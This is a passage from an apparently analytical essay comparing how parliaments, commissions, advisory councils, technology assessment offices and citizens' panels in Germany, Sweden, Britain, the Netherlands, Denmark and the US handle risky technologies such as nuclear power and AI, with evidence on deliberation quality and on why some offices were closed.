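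These findings support only a narrow claim about consensus democracy. Switzerland was the only consensus system in the sample, and the researchers classed Germany as competitive, although Lijphart places it moderately on the consensus side. The good results therefore come from a country where all the large parties govern together and parliament cannot bring the government down. They may not extend to a coalition that faces an opposition, as in Germany. Party discipline doesn't explain the whole gap, because Swiss members still showed more respect than a comparison group of American members and German members whose parties had given them a free vote.

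### How large the differences are

Bächtiger and Tschentscher describe the differences as rather subtle in substance, and they find something close to real deliberation only where the favourable conditions coincide. Their results show which effects are significant but not how large they are. The political theorist John Dryzek has similarly objected that the index can rank debates but cannot show whether any of them is good enough. Bächtiger and Lindell responded by choosing as a benchmark a Swiss committee that discussed a constitutional article on languages in the 1990s. It met in private, in a consensus system, on an issue that divided members only mildly. The table compares the committee's discussion with 4,805 speeches from the four countries, using percentages.

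| | All four countries | Swiss committee | Its four best sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two complete justifications | 39 | 53 | 68 |
| Appeal to the common good | 15 | 22 | 31 |
| Explicit respect for counterarguments | 12 | 26 | 39 |
| No respect for counterarguments | 24 | 10 | 7 |

Explicit respect was about twice as common in the Swiss committee as in the wider sample. But the committee had every favourable condition, so it is impossible to tell how much coalition rule, privacy and the mildness of the issue each contributed to the gap. The last column shows legislators at their best, because independent coders had picked those four sessions as close to the ideal. Nuclear power and advanced AI can divide legislators far more than a language article does, and legislators debating them in public would have few of these advantages.

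Better discussion also has a limited effect on decisions. Spörndli studied twenty debates in the German mediation committee, which settles disputes between the two chambers. Higher-quality debates led to more unanimous decisions, even after he allowed for the balance of power in the committee and how far apart its members' positions were at the start. They did not lead to decisions that did more for the worst-off, because how much a decision helped them depended on who held the votes. If this holds for technology policy, courteous and well-reasoned discussion will make it easier to agree on safety rules, but people who take no part in the discussion may gain little from it.

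Much of this research also explains debate by its setting, and Bächtiger and Hangartner (2010), in *When Deliberative Theory Meets Empirical Political Science*, criticise comparative scholars for largely neglecting the individuals involved. Individuals matter because even a parliament with ideal procedures may have no members who understand how a reactor fails.

### Why speeches rarely change votes

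Landwehr and Holzinger (2010), in *Institutional determinants of deliberative interaction*, tested whether a parliamentary debate changes what members want, using the Bundestag's January 2002 debate on whether Germany should allow imports of embryonic stem cells. The conditions looked promising because the parties had suspended discipline and none of the three motions (a ban, a permit and a compromise) had a majority beforehand.

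Only one of the 460 members who had signed a motion voted for a different motion in the first round. Among the other 138 members, 45 percent favoured the compromise, compared with 35 percent of the signatories. The debate may have caused this difference, but undecided people may simply prefer a middle option. Only 26 of the 138 answered a later survey, and one of them reported changing her mind.

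Landwehr and Holzinger divided a Bundestag debate and a citizens' discussion of the same issue into single acts such as asserting, asking and contradicting. Only 16 percent of the argumentative acts in the Bundestag responded to or questioned another speaker, compared with 56 percent among the citizens. Members of parliament had prepared their speeches and spoke in a fixed order, and none of them asked a question that the researchers counted as part of a dialogue.

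This is only one debate, and an unusual one. Parties usually instruct their members how to vote, which gives a speech even less chance of changing the result. Legislators who change their minds about a dangerous technology probably do so earlier, in a committee or a conversation with someone they trust.

### The case for organised opposition

Speeches that do not persuade other members may still inform the public. Bächtiger and Beste (2017), in *Deliberative Citizens, (Non)Deliberative Politicians*, argue that different settings need different kinds of talk. In public, politicians should give strong reasons for rival policies, and politeness matters less. In private negotiations, where they must reach agreement, listening and respect become more useful. On this view, an adversarial debate in the House of Commons can be valuable even though it scores badly for respect.

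Bächtiger and Beste also quote an objection from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. Coalitions, presidential systems and closed meetings all seem to improve discussion, but they also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame. The freedom to follow the better argument makes it easier for legislators to ignore the people who elected them.

An organised opposition reduces this problem because it gains politically from the government's mistakes. Andeweg explains its role through principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one person acts for another who cannot easily monitor them. Here, voters are the principals and ministers are their agents. Suppose inspectors find cracks in a reactor vessel and the minister shelves their report. A coalition partner that exposes this might bring down a government in which it holds several ministries, whereas an opposition member can ask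 about it in parliament the next day and has good reason to.

But coalition partners watch each other. Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, argue that coalition parties risk losing control of policy to whichever partner runs the ministry, particularly on issues that divide them, and that reviewing bills in the legislature gives them a chance to regain it. A green party might examine its partner's nuclear bill as closely as any opposition party would, and with better access to officials. This scrutiny is weakest on issues where the partners agree.

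An opposition party wants to win office, so it may exaggerate a small danger or attack the cost of a sensible precaution. It may also lack the information to scrutinise the government, since ministers control the civil service. If both parties in a two-party system support a technology, there may be no large party to criticise it, and plurality elections make it hard for a new party to enter parliament.

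The case for opposition is strongest when a party outside the government has both a reason to look for faults and the means to find them. Elections give it a reason, but whether it has the means depends on its procedural rights, including the right to demand documents, question witnesses and start an inquiry that the majority does not want.

### How a German Enquete commission works

Germany gives a parliamentary minority one of these rights. According to the Bundestag's *Enquete-Kommissionen* (2012), a chapter of its data handbook, the chamber created Enquete commissions in 1969 so that legislators could prepare difficult decisions with outside experts. Earlier commissions studied nuclear power in 1979–80 and gene technology in 1984–87.

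The Bundestag must set up a commission if a quarter of its members demand one in a motion that defines the commission's task, under rule 56 of its rules of procedure (*GO-BT*). An opposition with fewer seats than that cannot use this right on its own. After the 2013 election, a grand coalition left the two opposition parties with 127 of 631 seats, well short of a quarter, and the Bundestag temporarily lowered several of its thresholds for minority rights.

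The party groups then try to agree on the members, whom the president of the Bundestag appoints. If they cannot agree, each group names members in proportion to its size. Each group may also send one legislator, or more if the Bundestag so decides. Under the 2005 text of the rule, there should be no more than nine members besides these legislators, but the Bundestag can exceed that number, as it did for AI.

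In June 2018 the governing parties and three opposition parties jointly proposed a commission on artificial intelligence, so nobody had to use the quarter rule. The commission had 19 legislators and 19 experts, who met 94 times in full session and in project groups, according to INPUT Consulting (2020). The experts were full voting members. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* lists them under the parties. For example, it lists two computer scientists, Katharina Zweig, who studies algorithmic decisions, under the Left Party and Hannah Bast under the Greens.

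Letting each party nominate experts makes a panel harder to capture, because neither the government nor an industry can choose all its members. It also gives every large party someone it trusts to explain the evidence. But experts may feel obliged to defend the party that nominated them, and a scientist whose warning suits none of the parties may not get a seat.

Six project groups did the detailed work on the economy, the state, health, work and education, mobility, and the media. Some reached agreement, and the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) describes joint recommendations on transport. In the economy group, the majority wanted broad support for start-ups, data sharing and ambitious projects, but a footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) records a minority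 view that the state should support only AI that serves the common good. Members who disagree with the majority can also publish dissenting opinions in the final report, so a later government or court can see their objections, which is rarely possible after a private coalition bargain.

The commission presented its report on 28 October 2020. René Röspel, the Social Democrats' spokesman on the commission, said in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) that members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled for two years to produce about 800 pages. Rule 56 requires a commission to finish early enough for the Bundestag to debate its report before the next election. The rule does not oblige the government to respond to the recommendations. The commission dissolves after reporting, so it cannot check whether anyone follows them.

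Timing was also a problem. The government adopted a national AI strategy in November 2018, when the commission had barely begun. In a question published in April by the Bundestag (2020), members pressed ministers to put the commission's recommendations into practice immediately, before others took steps that would be hard to undo and might harm the public interest. Ministers had appointed a separate Data Ethics Commission, which reported a year before the parliamentary one. According to the Science Media Center's *Abschlussbericht der Datenethikkommission* (2019), that body's 240-page report made 75 recommendations and proposed five levels of regulation, with a full or partial ban on applications that could do unacceptable harm.

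The digital industry association Bitkom (2020) praised the parliamentary report as a work of reference with lasting value. In the weekly Jungle World, the journalist Julia Hoffmann complained that it had no convincing answers about AI in journalism (*Nicht besonders clever*, 2020). Neither reaction is evidence that the report changed policy.

The choice of project groups also mattered. The groups examined how AI would affect different parts of German life, and none focused on the loss of control over advanced systems or their catastrophic misuse. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) reported that 6 percent of German firms then used AI, so the omission was understandable. But it shows that a careful procedure with many parties and experts does not direct attention to a distant danger unless somebody writes that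 danger into the commission's task.

### Inquiries in Sweden and Britain

Sweden and Britain use other kinds of inquiry, and several countries have permanent councils. The table compares six of these bodies.

| Body | Who starts its inquiries | Who chooses its members | Government's duty to reply | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Enquete commission | Bundestag, or a quarter of its members | Party groups | None | Its report or an election |
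| Swedish inquiry | Government | Government | None, but consultation follows | Its report |
| British select committee | The committee itself | Members of Parliament | By convention, within two months | A change in Commons rules |
| British royal commission | Government | Government | None | Its report, or ministers if it is permanent |
| Dutch Scientific Council | The council or the government | Government | Written response to parliament | A new law |
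| UK Climate Change Committee | Statute sets its main reports | UK and devolved governments | By law, with a deadline | A new law |

Swedish governments routinely appoint inquiries before they propose important legislation. The cabinet writes the terms of reference and chooses either a single investigator or a committee, which may include legislators from several parties. The inquiry publishes its report in an official series. The ministry then sends the report to agencies, local authorities, employers, unions and other organisations for written comment, a stage known as *remiss*. Anyone else may comment. The ministry usually drafts its bill only after this stage.

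*Remiss* makes some of concertation public. An industry can still argue for weaker rules, but its critics can read the same proposal and reply, and journalists can compare the ministry's bill with what each side asked for. Capture is more likely at the beginning, because the government sets the inquiry's question. It could ask how to license a technology but not whether to permit it. Governments have also increasingly preferred single investigators to cross-party committees, which makes inquiries faster but gives the opposition less chance to influence the report before publication.

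British select committees are an exception to the government's control of the House of Commons. The present system of committees that shadow government departments dates from 1979. Since 2010 the whole House has elected most committee chairs by secret ballot, so ministers cannot simply remove a troublesome one. Each party's MPs elect the party's other committee members. Committees choose their own subjects, call witnesses and usually try to produce a unanimous report. They are the most consensual part of a majoritarian parliament because government backbenchers and opposition members can examine a problem together without voting on a bill.

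Meg Russell and Meghan Benton followed seven committees between 1997 and 2010 and found that governments accepted about 40 percent of their recommendations. Calls for minor changes succeeded most often, but about a third of calls for significant changes also succeeded. Acceptance doesn't prove influence, since ministers may have planned the change already. But a count of recommendations also leaves out cases where a department changes course because its officials expect hostile questions. A government can still easily neglect a recommendation, because a polite reply that commits it to nothing satisfies the convention of replying within two months.

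Royal commissions carry more prestige but have less power to choose their subject. Ministers decide whether to appoint one, what it will study and who will sit on it. Once it has begun, convention makes it awkward for them to interfere, and it can depart far from its sponsors' wishes, as New Zealand's Royal Commission on the Electoral System did. Britain has often used less formal inquiries for similar work, including Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research. All of these bodies depend on a later government to act, and a government can appoint one to postpone a hard decision.

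British ministers can close a permanent royal commission without a vote in Parliament if no statute protects it. The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which had no such protection, advised governments for four decades and chose many of its own subjects. David Cameron's government closed it in 2011 as part of a programme of spending cuts, so in this case having a coalition in power did not protect an independent source of long-term advice.

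### Standing councils in the Netherlands and Britain

The Dutch Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR) has a firmer legal basis. It began work in 1972, and a 1976 law made it permanent. It advises the government on long-term questions that span ministries. Its members, mostly professors, serve for five years and set their own programme after consulting the prime minister. The cabinet appoints them, so it could in principle choose people likely to agree with it, but it cannot dictate their conclusions or prevent publication.

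A consensus democracy can also abolish its advisory bodies. The Netherlands abolished most of them in 1997 because politicians thought there were too many and they slowed decisions down. The WRR survived, and its broad remit may have helped, since no single ministry could regard the council as an obstacle to its own plans.

The council published its report on AI, *Mission AI*, in 2021, after the government asked how AI would affect public values. *Mission AI* describes AI as a "system technology", comparable to electricity or the combustion engine, whose effects spread throughout society over decades. It sets the government five tasks: correcting false ideas about AI, adapting institutions to it, involving the people affected, regulating it, and securing the country's international position. The cabinet replied in writing in 2022. The report has a longer time horizon than most legislation,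 but it treats exaggerated fears of AI as a problem alongside exaggerated hopes, and it pays much more attention to gradual social change than to rare catastrophes. The council was free to choose this approach because it is scientifically independent, and other scholars might have chosen differently.

Britain's Climate Change Committee has a narrower task and more influence over the government's timetable. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, it recommends carbon budgets, which limit the country's emissions over five-year periods, and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers must publish a response to each progress report by a fixed date. They may set a budget at a different level from the one the committee recommends, but they must explain why.

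The committee grew from the same party competition as the Act itself, rather than from a wish to take climate policy out of politics. Cameron proposed a "Carbon Audit Office" in October 2005 while seeking the Conservative leadership, and the idea became part of his party's challenge to Labour. Under pressure to match the Conservatives, Labour ministers began work in 2006 on a similar body, which they saw partly as a way to avoid blame for unpopular decisions. The main campaign for a climate law had focused on binding annual targets and had not asked for such a committee.

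Governments set the first six carbon budgets at the levels the committee recommended. This is impressive, though ministers can agree to a distant target before they have to take the measures needed to meet it. Ariadne's *Mapping variation in institutions for climate policymaking* compares Britain, Germany, Sweden and Australia, using documents and 22 interviews with experts. It finds that advisory bodies help politicians share an understanding of the problem, and that scheduled reports and replies repeatedly return climate policy to the agenda. There is therefore good evidence that the committee draws attention to climate policy. However, Ariadne found no research that traced stricter policy back to better information or more regular debate.

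Australia shows that a statute can do little to protect an advisory body's influence if the government changes its mind. The Labor government and the Greens could not agree on a target for cutting emissions, so in 2011 they decided to create an independent Climate Change Authority to recommend one. Each side expected the recommendation to favour its own position. By the time the authority proposed a 15 percent cut, Tony Abbott had won the 2013 election and was dismantling their climate policy. His government also tried to abolish the authority. The Senate blocked the abolition but could not make ministers listen to the authority's advice.

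Denmark's Climate Council began in 2014 with a limited remit, and the law set no numerical targets against which to judge the government. After the 2019 election, the Social Democrats needed the support of parties to their left, which demanded a stronger law. Eight of the ten parties in parliament agreed on one, and a new act in 2020 gave the council a larger role. This broad support came late, but several parties would now have to change their minds before the council lost its position.

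The British committee no longer has that kind of support. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. A simple majority could repeal it, which would also end the committee's legal duties. Because abolition requires legislation, it would at least be public and slow enough for opponents to organise.

The committee also has the advantage that it can compare each year's measured emissions with a legal limit, so ministers who fall behind have to explain a specific number. No similar figure shows whether a country is close to a reactor accident, the release of a dangerous organism or the loss of control over an AI system. A council on those dangers could count inspections, near misses and overdue safety measures, but a government could do badly on all three for years without any visible harm.

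## Technology assessment offices that serve parliaments

Ministers can consult a whole civil service about a new technology, while most legislators have only a few assistants. Parliamentary technology assessment is meant to narrow this gap by giving legislatures organised studies of a technology's likely effects and the policy options. Unlike a commission of inquiry, an assessment office is permanent and takes up one subject after another. It works for the legislature, whereas the Dutch and British councils mainly advise ministers.

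### From a legislator's question to a finished report

Germany's office, the Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag (TAB), has advised the Bundestag since 1990. Legislators propose its topics and choose among them. In spring 2026 Karl Lauterbach, who chairs the research committee, asked for ideas, and the party groups and specialist committees proposed about 50. A smaller group of legislators shortlisted topics, TAB drew up project plans, and the committee adopted them on 24 June. The programme has three full projects and nine short studies, which will run one after another until the end of 2027. Six other topics will get only a short briefing paper.

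Several of the studies are about AI, including its use in health care and the potential and risks of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Others cover antibiotic resistance, tiny plastic particles and research with both civilian and military uses. Since every proposal comes from within the Bundestag, a remote danger gets a study only if a party or committee asks for one and the others agree.

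The parties also have to agree at every later stage. According to TAB (2026), a small group with one legislator from each party group prepares all decisions by consensus, from the choice of topic to the acceptance of the finished report. Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run the office under contract, commission papers from outside experts, and present each report to the legislators before it is accepted. Once every party has accepted a report, none can easily dismiss it as an opponent's work. The consensus rule presumably also allows one party to delay a report it dislikes or to press for softer wording.

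TAB usually publishes a four-page summary in German and English alongside the full report, and it may present the findings in committee or at a public event. In 2024 and 2025 it finished eight full projects and six short studies. Elections interrupt its work, and after the early election of February 2025 the legislators' group did not resume its monthly meetings until September.

### A German report on AI and biological weapons

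TAB's report no. 217 examines whether AI could help people make biological weapons. The Bundestag commissioned the study in 2024 or 2025, and it appeared in summer 2026. A summary, TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026), describes three developments behind the concern: large language models might spread dangerous knowledge, specialised biological models might help design proteins or pathogens, and robots are automating more laboratory work.

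The researchers conclude that existing studies do not settle whether AI makes biological weapons significantly easier to produce. They think this particularly unlikely for people without specialist training and laboratory experience. However, they stress that future developments are very uncertain and the consequences could be serious, so they recommend continuous monitoring. The report also discusses several precautions:

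- Companies that make DNA to order would have to run safety checks on every order.
- Developers would restrict access to powerful biological AI models, with stricter controls for riskier ones.
- Governments would strengthen international controls.
- Governments would improve their ability to respond to pandemics and other biological threats.

Legislators do not need to resolve the scientific dispute before choosing among these options. Checks on DNA orders and better pandemic preparation would help even if AI made no difference, because they also protect against attackers who do not use it. The case for restricting AI models depends much more on the disputed evidence. Legislators can cite the lack of proof to oppose such restrictions or the uncertainty to support them.

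Members of the Bundestag discussed the findings with academics and other experts at a public hearing on 8 July 2026. For any of the options presented there to become law, the government or a party group would still have to introduce a bill.

### How the US Congress built an office of its own

The US Congress created the first of these offices. In the early 1960s its members complained that they had to rely on the executive branch for technical advice. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett said that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had devised a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress early indications of a technology's likely benefits and harms.

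The two parties shared control of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Its board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the director, who had no vote. A council of ten outside members and the heads of two other congressional agencies advised the board. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves, for the committee's senior minority member or for a majority of the committee. The board could also order a study, as could the director after consulting the board. The minority party therefore could not require a study on its own, but it held half the votes on the board.

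The budget of the US Office of Technology Assessment grew from $2 million in the 1974 fiscal year to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress limited the office's own staff to 143 during the office's last decade, and the office also hired many contractors. The office produced about 750 publications, including full assessments, background papers and workshop proceedings.

The board of the US Office of Technology Assessment had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but the office was still drawn into party politics in its early years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had left, and a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board then stopped taking part in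 hiring and in choosing advisory panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, made avoiding partisan disputes a priority.

In 1984 the Pentagon asked the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to withdraw a paper that questioned President Reagan's planned missile shield. The office's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper. They advised him to keep it, and the office refused to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, considered the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence and accused some of the office's staff of political bias. The office stayed neutral by not telling Congress what to do, but it was willing to publish a technical judgement that angered one side.

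### Why the office stayed neutral and still closed

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* argues that whether experts become partisan when they work close to politicians depends on the institution they serve. A president can reward advisers who support the administration's programme. The Office of Technology Assessment answered to committees in both chambers of Congress and to members of both parties, many of whom could damage it. Taking sides would have alienated some of them, so the office had a strong reason to set out options without recommending one. In Bimber's account, the office stayed neutral in order to survive, and its staff could do so whatever their private opinions.

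His theory suggests that an office will be more careful to stay neutral when several parties control it. Germany's consensus rule is designed to create this incentive. In the United States, the incentive came from a Congress with many centres of power and an evenly divided board.

Congress closed the office, despite its neutrality, after Republicans won both chambers in 1994 and set out to cut government spending. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said the office had done a good job but duplicated the work of other agencies. Another Republican, Amo Houghton, proposed moving most of its analysts and money to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that a merger would harm the research service, and the transfer did not become law. Congress provided $3.6 million for the closure, and the office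 had no funding after February 1996.

Explanations for the office's closure differ. Critics in Congress had long complained that its reports arrived after decisions had been made, since a thorough study could take eighteen months or more. The Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand, saying that too few members used the office. Hennen and Nierling, in *Taking Stock of TA in Europe and Abroad*, note that many observers instead emphasise Republicans' suspicion that it was a tool of the Democrats. An essay in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) calls the office an easy choice for cuts and quotes Bimber's observation that it had a less formal role in policymaking than the other congressional agencies.

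These explanations are compatible. Packard's praise suggests that open hostility was not the only cause, though a politician may have preferred to cite duplication rather than bias. The office was somewhat useful to everyone but essential to few, so it had only weak defenders when the majority changed.

### What has replaced it

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took over part of the work. Congress asked it for a trial study in 2001, and the agency chose to study the use of biometric technology, such as fingerprint recognition, at the border. By 2019 it had produced 16 technology assessments. That year, at Congress's direction, it created a dedicated office and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140. The Congressional Research Service points out that no statute gives the agency this task. Congress assigned it through the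 reports that accompany its annual spending bills.

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, published two draft bills to strengthen these arrangements. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would make the auditors' technology office permanent, and the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create a science and technology adviser's office within the legislative branch.

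Other legislators want to revive the old office. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final spending law left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats supported a request for the same amount (Capitol Hill Citizen, 2025). The latest attempt is a bipartisan bill for a Congressional Office of Technology, introduced in late October 2026 with about two months left to pass it. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and might borrow scientists from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill does not specify any funding.

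An answer prepared in two weeks would help a member prepare for a hearing but could not replace a full assessment. Scientists on leave from industry would know the latest technology, though some might later return to a company they had assessed.

The American case also qualifies the idea that veto players protect existing policy. An agency that depends on annual funding can lose it if either chamber refuses to approve it, even when nobody has the votes to repeal the law that created the agency. Since 1995, the same need for agreement between the chambers has helped keep the office closed.

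### Four ways to organise an office

Hennen and Nierling describe three standard forms of parliamentary technology assessment in Europe: a committee of legislators, an office serving parliament and an independent institute. Germany's contracted institute differs from an office inside parliament because the Bundestag can replace its contractor without abolishing the service. The table draws on comparative research and on the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies.

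| Body | Form | Legal origin | Who oversees it | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPECST, France | Committee of legislators | Law of 1983 | Legislators | Parliament |
| POST, Britain | Office inside parliament | Charity, then part of parliament from 1992 | Legislators and scientists | Parliament |
| TAB, Germany | Institute under contract | Bundestag resolution of 1989 | Legislators | Parliament |
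| Rathenau Instituut, Netherlands | Independent public institute | Ministerial decree of 1986 | Board appointed by a minister | Government |
| TA-SWISS, Switzerland | Independent public institute | Trial programme from 1992, later a foundation | People from politics and academia | Government and scientific academies |
| Danish Board of Technology, until 2012 | Independent public institute | Law of 1995, replacing a temporary board | Its own board | Government |

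French legislators are unusual because they write the reports themselves, with help from staff. Parliament voted unanimously to create the committee after debates on subjects including nuclear power and space had convinced members that they could not assess the government's choices. Legislators who have studied a technology themselves can argue about it with authority in the chamber, but they may find it harder to set aside their party's position.

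British legislators leave the research to scientific staff who work close to them, while German legislators contract it out to more distant researchers for five years at a time. The Bundestag's first contractor was the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, which had an obvious interest in one of the technologies that the office might assess.

The Dutch and Swiss institutes have no serving legislators on their boards. They are meant to inform the public as well as parliament, so they still have an audience if legislators lose interest. But they depend on money from governments whose technology policy they may criticise.

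### Does the form follow the political system?

*TA Practices in Europe* (Ganzevles and van Est, 2012) classifies these bodies by how much parliament, government, science and society take part in their work. The table combines these groups with each country's position on Lijphart's executives-parties dimension. It leaves out Catalonia and the European Parliament, and counts Flanders with Belgium.

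| Who mainly takes part | Consensus side | Majoritarian side |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament | Finland, Italy | France, Greece |
| Parliament and science | Germany | Britain, United States (until 1995) |
| Parliament, science and society | Flanders (until 2012), Denmark (from 2012) | None |
| Science and government | Austria | None |
| All four | Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland | United States (Government Accountability Office) |

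The form of a country's technology assessment office does not closely match its type of democracy. Finland, a consensus democracy, shares a category with majoritarian France and Greece, and Germany, also a consensus democracy, shares one with majoritarian Britain. Wider participation is more common in consensus democracies, which fits their habit of including organised groups in policymaking. But the table includes few majoritarian countries, so the pattern may be due to chance.

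The classification also depends partly on judgement. Van Est, Ganzevles and Nentwich explain in *Modeling Parliamentary Technology Assessment in Relational Terms* that research teams gave each sphere a percentage for its part in nine features, such as funding, staff and choice of topics, and weighted all nine equally. The teams included people who worked for the offices they were scoring. A different weight for funding could move an office into another category.

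The relationship between legislature and government may matter more to the size of a technology assessment office than the number of parties in the cabinet. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, points out that American legislators have to write the laws themselves, while civil servants do more of that work in parliamentary systems. This helps to explain why Congress once employed 143 people for technology assessment, whereas the whole Dutch institute had about 50 staff and Norway's secretariat had nine, according to EPTA's 2017 figures. A parliament that mostly amends government bills needs fewer experts, but its members still need independent advice to judge whether a minister has overlooked a danger.

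### How Denmark closed its board by agreement

Denmark is a strong test of whether consensus democracy protects independent advice, because its technology assessment office should have been hard to close. The Danish Board of Technology was well known abroad, partly for its consensus conferences, in which lay panels question experts. A 1995 law had made it a permanent public institution, so closing it would take an act of parliament, and Danish governments usually need other parties' votes to pass one.

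On 15 November 2011 Denmark's new centre-left government agreed with five other parties to add 300 million kroner to the following year's research reserve. The notes to the bill, published by the parliament, the Folketing, record that ending the Danish Board of Technology's grant would pay for part of the increase. The votes were easy to find because the three governing parties and their five partners were all the Danish parties that had won seats in the election two months earlier.

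Three days after the deal, the board's sister offices abroad sent the Danish parliament an open letter, EPTA (2011), which praised the board's leading role and warned that closing it could cut Denmark off from international cooperation. The chairwoman of the German parliament's research committee also sent a letter, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*. Despite the letters, the government introduced its bill, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), on 1 February 2012, and parliament repealed the board's statute.

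The organisation survived as a private non-profit foundation, which took over the name in June 2012. EPTA describes the foundation as earning its income from commercial activities and using the proceeds for the common good. It could still advise legislators, but it now had to find clients to pay for its work. Such a body will find it much harder to investigate subjects that no client wants to fund, and these may well include distant dangers.

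The ministry argued that it needed the money for strategic research and that the board did not do research. Hennen and Nierling observe that the research ministry had nevertheless funded the board for decades. They also report a suggestion that the board's formal ties to parliament had left it without a strong public profile. Like the American office, the board therefore had many people who approved of it but few who would give up something else to keep it.

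The Danish case is strong evidence that consensus systems do not automatically protect parliamentary technology assessment offices. A veto player protects a policy only if it cares enough to use the veto. In Denmark, the board was a small item in the package the parties negotiated, and all of them preferred accepting the package to vetoing it. Their agreement also left no large opposition party to defend the board.

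Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, closed its parliamentary institute at about the same time. Some members of parliament believed that it should not pay for research, and that other researchers were already doing similar work. The institute's former director told an interviewer that "independence also means that nobody will defend you when you are in trouble". Britain's office has survived several changes of government in a majoritarian system. Three closures are too few to compare how often offices survive in the two systems, especially as most European offices are in consensus democracies.

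### What influence these offices have

TAB's report on its work in 2024 and 2025 lists several signs of interest. Annual visitors to its website rose from about 50,000 to more than 75,000, and newspapers and specialist sites mentioned it more than 100 times. Its work on recycled materials contributed to talks between ministries about a national strategy, and its study of cybersecurity in the food supply led to discussions with federal and state authorities. These contacts are better evidence of influence than the visitor numbers, but they do not show that any law changed. TAB acknowledges that download figures cannot show how closely people engaged with a report.

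Evidence about the American office is also mixed. The Congressional Research Service says the office's assessments helped shape debates and laws on defence, energy, the environment and health. Yet in 1979 Senator Jim Sasser passed on colleagues' complaints that most of its studies gathered dust in a warehouse. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had arrived well after the decision. None of them had measured how often a report changed a member's vote.

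Measuring the influence of these offices would be difficult. Researchers could count how many select committee recommendations British governments accepted, but they can't do the same for an assessment that sets out four options without choosing one. Several sources may also support the same option. If Germany made safety checks on DNA orders compulsory, for example, the report by TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, would be only one possible cause, since scientists and governments elsewhere had already proposed such checks. A report's most useful effect may even be to stop someone from introducing a bad bill, which would be hard to observe.

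An office may have to give up some influence to survive. Van Est and colleagues quote the political scientists Laura Cruz-Castro and Luis Sanz-Menéndez, who argue that the best strategies for survival often conflict with the desire for direct impact. Working closely with the current majority can bring quick results, but the next majority may punish the office for it. Researchers led by David Cash and William Clark found that useful advice has to be relevant to the decision, technically credible and fair in its users' eyes. Most attempts to improve one of these qualities weakened the others. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that the American office achieved credibility and fairness but never became relevant enough to its users.

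Richard Sclove, a critic discussed by the Congressional Research Service, argued that the American office gave a misleading impression of objectivity, because its staff had to make value judgements when choosing which effects of a technology to study. He also thought it failed to draw on the informed views of ordinary people. Some former employees strongly disagreed and said that outside participation had been central to its method. But one of them, Fred Wood, conceded that the participation was not always balanced. It came mainly through representatives of organised groups, so people outside such groups had much less chance to influence what the office studied.

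## Citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences

Technology assessment offices mostly hear from experts and organised groups, while citizens' panels bring in people who belong to neither. A consensus conference is a Danish procedure in which a small lay panel questions experts in public and writes a report. A citizens' assembly is usually larger, and its members are residents chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Neither can make law, so a panel that takes a distant danger seriously still needs a government or parliament to act on its advice.

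### How a Danish consensus conference works

Hendriks (2005), in *Lay Citizen Deliberations*, traces the consensus conference to a 1977 American model in which experts met to assess medical technologies. The Danish Board of Technology replaced the experts with lay people and held its first conference in 1987. It had run more than 20 by 2011, according to Participedia, an online record of public participation projects.

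Preparation takes six months to a year. The board picks a controversial subject, preferably one that parliament will soon have to decide on, and appoints a committee of experts and interested parties. The encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences* explains that this committee covers the full range of opinion and checks the background material for bias. The board then advertises in newspapers for volunteers, who send a letter about themselves and their reasons for applying. It chooses about 15 applicants who roughly reflect the population and, as the Context Institute notes, have no significant knowledge of the subject or particular interest in it.

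The panel meets over three weekends, about a month apart. At the first, members read the background material and discuss it with a facilitator. By the end of the second, they have written the questions they want answered and chosen their experts from a list the committee provides. Unlike participants in a focus group, they can raise matters the organisers never thought of.

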